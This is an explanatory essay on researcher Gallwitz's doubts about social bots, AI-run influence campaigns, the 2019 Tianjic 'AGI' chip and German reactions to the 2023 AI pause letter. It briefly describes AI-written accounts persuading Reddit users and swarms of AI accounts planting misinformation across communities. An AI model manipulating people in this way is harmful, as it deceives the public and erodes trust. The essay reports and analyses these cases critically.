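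When Gallwitz pointed out that conversational bots were impossible, some researchers agreed but insisted that there must at least be simple ones, which repeated slogans or retweeted other people's. He answered that a Twitter user reaches people by having many followers or by writing something so funny, original or provocative that others pass it on, and that dull automated posts attract neither followers nor shares. Such posts also faced a lot of competition, as Twitter had reported 152 million daily users that month.

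He and Kreil later gave the example of one of the partly automated accounts in their vaccine sample. It belonged to a hospital doctor who used a commercial service to tweet about hospital topics and gained 11 followers in a year. But many people who write all their own tweets have no more followers than that. The same sample also included a program that retweeted anything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy and had about 1,000 followers, so a dull account can evidently attract followers if it is useful.

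Language models weaken the premise that automated posts must be dull. Gallwitz's description of ChatGPT's style was fair for its default writing, but users can ask for sarcasm or outrage, and an operator can generate fifty versions of a joke and post the best one.

Recent influence campaigns nevertheless give his argument some support. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations, according to The Record's article *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments appeared to draw little attention, but the operators also invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. OpenAI said the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose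 local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the Russian operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

Both groups relied on the credibility of a newspaper or an institute, not on AI-written posts alone. This fits Gallwitz's view that a serious manipulator would invest in people and good material. His forecast holds up less well, because people were by then using ChatGPT for political manipulation on social media and elsewhere. OpenAI can describe only the operations it detects, and the least successful ones may be the easiest to notice.

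The Reddit experiment shows another gap in his argument. An account on r/changemyview needs no followers, because people who post opinions there have asked for replies and will probably read them. A reply on Twitter also reaches the person it answers. Gallwitz was thinking of an account that tries to sway a whole country, where audience size matters. An operator who wants to influence a few hundred chosen people, or wear down one politician, doesn't need followers.

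Other researchers worry about large numbers of accounts acting together. *AI swarms are mass producing credible misinformation* (2026) reports their argument that groups of AI-run accounts could plant the same story in many separate communities, until people in each believe that everyone agrees. No single account would need to be popular. Ulrike Klinger had feared something similar from the simpler bots of 2019. The mechanism is plausible, and producing the text, once the main expense, is now cheap. But the researchers describe what such swarms may be able to do and give no case of one changing a public debate.

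Cornelius Puschmann, a communication researcher at the University of Bremen, goes further in *Three Years of ChatGPT*, an interview for the university's magazine. He says that AI-driven bots increase polarisation and erode trust, and that democracies need transparency rules and responsible platforms. The interviewer asks why social bots are "so effective" at amplifying divisive content, assuming a point that Gallwitz disputes. Bots that can argue now exist, but the evidence that they sway the public is still much weaker than the interviewer implies.

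## Artificial general intelligence and the 2023 call for a pause

Gallwitz has explained his views on bots and chatbots at length, but much less is on record about his views on AGI or the dangers of AI. Only the titles of his 2019 and 2023 statements for Science Media Center Germany are available. No newspaper appears to have quoted either statement, so there is no sign that journalists used him to counter the enthusiasts in 2019 or the people who called for a pause in 2023. Other experts' and reporters' reactions to the same news are on record.

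### The chip that steered a bicycle

In 2019, Tsinghua University presented a bicycle that, according to the press release at Nature Asia, balanced without a rider, obeyed spoken commands, followed a person and avoided obstacles. Luping Shi's team built it to demonstrate the Tianjic chip, which could run two kinds of AI that normally need different hardware.

One kind is the artificial neural network, the basis of most commercial AI. Each of its units adds up the numbers it receives and passes on another number. The other kind, the spiking neural network, imitates the brain more closely. Its units send a short pulse only after they have received enough input, so the timing of the pulses carries information. Lei Deng, one of the chip's developers, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Combined Intelligence* (2019) that the reason for imitating the brain is that it still does many tasks better than a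 computer.

The *Nature* paper *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* argued that the incompatible hardware was slowing AGI development. Tianjic has many small cores that engineers can configure for either kind of network. According to MIT Technology Review's *This autonomous bicycle shows China’s rising AI chip expertise*, the bicycle used neural networks for obstacle detection, balance and voice recognition, and ran conventional software alongside them.

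This was good engineering but only weak evidence of progress towards AGI. The chip was general in the kinds of network it could run, whereas AGI would have to be general in the tasks it could do, and the researchers had chosen the bicycle's tasks in advance. Even with a chip that could run every kind of network, someone would still have to find a network that can do everything.

The researchers worded their main claim fairly carefully, saying they expected the study to "stimulate AGI development by paving the way to more generalized hardware platform" (TechNode, 2019). The SMC's heading left out the hardware platform, so its "allegedly" cast doubt on a bolder claim than this one. The omission was understandable, though, because the researchers had put AGI in their paper's title.

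Reporters already doubted the AGI claim. TechNode called it "probably overblown", and MIT Technology Review found it "a bit bold". Synced's *Nature Cover Story* (2019) was more favorable, writing that *Nature* had "boosted the case for AGI". It also described a divided field, in which many experts considered AGI a far-fetched dream, while Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had said in November 2018 that people should take the prospect of near-term AGI seriously.

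Much of the technology press doubted the claim, and Gallwitz probably did too. Six months later he complained that people had unrealistic ideas of AI, although he was writing about chatbots and not about this chip.

Later events did not support the researchers' argument about hardware. The language models that revived the debate about AGI after 2022 are artificial neural networks that run mostly on graphics processors, and their developers did not need a chip that could also run spiking networks.

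### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published its letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause of at least six months to agree on shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

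In a passage that Murray quotes in a University of California article, the signatories argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that "no one — not even their creators — can understand, predict, or reliably control". They warned of machine-made propaganda, job losses to automation, machines that might make people obsolete, and a loss of control over civilisation. The letter eventually gathered more than 20,000 signatures, including those of AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

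The argument for a pause rests on two claims, which a critic can attack separately. The first is that AI was becoming good enough at human tasks to matter on this scale. The second is that developers could not control what they were building and that competition kept them from slowing down. Someone who accepted both claims could still doubt that a pause was the right remedy or could work. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at UC Irvine, told Murray that he had signed the letter on the first day but had some doubts about whether a real pause was possible worldwide.

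### Gallwitz's statement of April 2023

*Regulierung von KI*, a Science Media Center Germany (SMC) page on a later briefing about regulation, includes a reading list that classes the SMC's 3 April collection on the risks of AI research as a "Rapid Reaction". The SMC had already held briefings on language models on 26 January and 23 March. The collection's date and format make it very likely that Gallwitz, Frank Hutter and Jessica Heesen were responding to the letter, but it is not known what Gallwitz and Hutter argued or whether they disagreed.

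The letter warned of propaganda, among other things. Gallwitz had addressed this subject a few months earlier, in his forecast to The Decoder about political manipulation on Twitter. Unless he had changed his mind since then, he would have found this warning exaggerated, at least for Twitter.

This does not show that he also dismissed the risk of losing control of AI. His documented arguments concern what programs can write and whether anybody reads it. A person can think that machines are far from human intelligence and still worry about a poor system being in charge of something important. Gallwitz's judgement of chatbots in 2020 concerned their capability, which has since improved beyond what he described, and his forecast about Twitter concerned one particular danger. Neither was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or about human extinction.

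### How Germany received the letter

German politicians showed little interest in a pause, and none had called for one by the time AICGS, an American institute that studies Germany, published *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium* (2023). A moratorium would not have fitted the governing parties' 2021 coalition agreement, which named AI as a key field for the country's future. The German debate was about narrower questions, such as whether pupils and students could use the new programs for homework and exams.

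AICGS also reports two objections from Europe. Some critics accused the Future of Life Institute of fuelling the hype about AI. A warning that a product may end civilisation does make the product sound powerful, but this objection does not address whether the warning is true. Others feared that a moratorium would give competitors outside Europe an advantage. The letter was addressed to laboratories everywhere, so this would happen only if those competitors ignored it, but nobody had a way to make them comply.

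The letter made a stronger impression on some journalists. In a Nuremberg newspaper, Alexander Jungkunz compared AI researchers to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop until his master returns and breaks the spell. Jungkunz saw no such master for AI and thought the experts' demand sounded like a plea for one.

Urs Gasser, who heads the chair of public policy and technology at TUM, wanted legislation. In an interview that the Technical University of Munich (2023) published on the same day as the SMC collection, he said it would help if the prominent signatories pressed American lawmakers instead of calling for a pause. Laws last longer than six months and also bind unwilling companies. But his proposal depended on Congress, which he described as gridlocked on AI and did not expect to act without pressure.

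Another proposal was for Europe to build a large public research centre. The Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI now*, which features Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen, as its expert, calls for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The centre would be open to researchers worldwide and would help European AI companies grow. Public authorities would be responsible for product safety. The proposal is compatible with a pause, because a public centre could do the safety research that the signatories wanted. However, the centre would take years to build and would not slow anyone down in the meantime.

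### Extinction or everyday harm

New open letters and warnings were appearing almost weekly when Science Media Center Germany held its briefing on regulation later in 2023. Matthias Kettemann, a professor of innovation law at Innsbruck who also works at the Leibniz-HBI in Hamburg, opened by firmly rejecting the most serious ones. According to the transcript, he called talk of human extinction *Angstmacherei* (scaremongering) and objected to putting hypothetical risks ahead of smaller dangers that already existed.

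Kettemann was right that legislators have limited time. But a hypothetical risk is not necessarily small, and a danger that has not yet occurred may still deserve attention if the damage would be permanent. To support his argument, he would need to give some reason to think that extinction is very unlikely, or that work on preventing it takes effort away from addressing present harms. Some measures, such as testing a system before release, would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction.

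The other two experts at the briefing kept to practical questions about the AI Act, the EU's AI law, which was still under negotiation. Ulrike von Luxburg, who works on the theory of machine learning in Tübingen, asked which forms of transparency were technically possible and what to do where they were not. She also suggested creating a federal authority with the expertise to judge AI systems, because none existed. She came closer than Kettemann to the concern in the letter about systems that nobody understands, but she drew no conclusion about a pause.

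Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute wanted liability to cover the whole supply chain. She compared the chain to one person selling clay, a second making a vase from it and a third throwing the vase at somebody's head. In her view all three should be liable, but the draft law dealt mainly with the clay seller.

Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), also worried more about ordinary failures than about superintelligence. Commenting on an expert report about the risks of AI, he told the science news service idw that the greatest danger he saw was from faulty systems, which could gradually influence society as they became part of everyday life. This worry doesn't depend on AGI, and a sceptic about machine intelligence could share it, since faulty systems are dangerous partly because people trust them too much.

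### German opinion since 2023

The SMC has returned to AGI several times. Its December 2023 briefing, *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* ("Is AI on the way to superintelligence?"), also covered alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. The panel included Heesen, Hoos, Kristian Kersting and Marcus Liwicki. For its August 2025 briefing on language models and AGI, the SMC invited a linguist and an ethicist as well as Hoos. The SMC lists Jonas Geiping, whose research group in Tübingen works on AI safety, as a member of its August 2026 panel.

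German researchers disagree about AI risk and safety. Alexander Koch, Benjamin Paaßen and Elizabeth Herbert organised *The AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, their account of a Bielefeld workshop, around this disagreement. They write that scientists broadly agree that AI should be safe but disagree to a surprising degree about which risks are likely and which safety strategies are promising.

Some sceptics still argue that AGI is impossible in principle. An opinion article in Physik Journal (2025) argues that learning changes the physical structure of a person's brain, whereas in a computer it changes only the numbers in the registers. The article concludes that software must obey the laws of mathematics, but biological intelligence need not, so any AI is subject to the limits of mathematics. As an example, it gives Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent system of rules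 rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a machine to list its axioms, leaves some true statements unprovable.

The argument fails at the step from brains to mathematics. A stored number is also a physical state, such as an electric charge, and the fact that brains rewire themselves does not mean that a computer could not reproduce what the rewiring achieves. The argument needs an example of something the brain does that no computation can match. Gödel's theorem doesn't provide one, because nobody has shown that people can reliably recognise the truths that a given formal system cannot prove. A machine with mathematical limits could still outperform people at nearly everything, or do great harm.

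Gallwitz's case against conversational bots rested on the limits of the programs of 2020, so new technology could prove it out of date. That made it a better kind of argument than one from Gödel's theorem, which new technology could not refute.

Other German commentators accept that AI has advanced quickly but distrust the way people talk about it. In *The Brain is not the Benchmark*, a guest article for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, Karger (2026) acknowledges that some applications of AI are astonishing. He also notes that the results are closely tied to investment and that AI has come to look like the "core competence for saving the world".

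Andreas Dengel of DFKI is more pointed in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had declared that "we are now in the singularity", the point at which AI advances so fast that people can no longer foresee or control what follows. Dengel calls this picture deceptive and points out that OpenAI is one of the companies pushing AI forward most aggressively. Its commercial interest is a good reason to check what Altman says, but it does not make him wrong. Dengel was accusing a company that was speeding up AI development of creating hype, whereas critics in 2023 had made that accusation against people who wanted to stop it.

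The public argument about AI's dangers continued in September 2026. *Managerin an Techbosse* (2026), an agency story in the Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung, addressed whether alarm about AI was exaggerated, as predictions of doom were unsettling people. Its headline reported a demand from Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, the new managing director of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, that technology bosses open up the "black box" of AI. Companies could certainly publish more about how they train and test their systems, but they may not be able to explain why a system gives a particular answer, a technical problem that von Luxburg had raised three years earlier.
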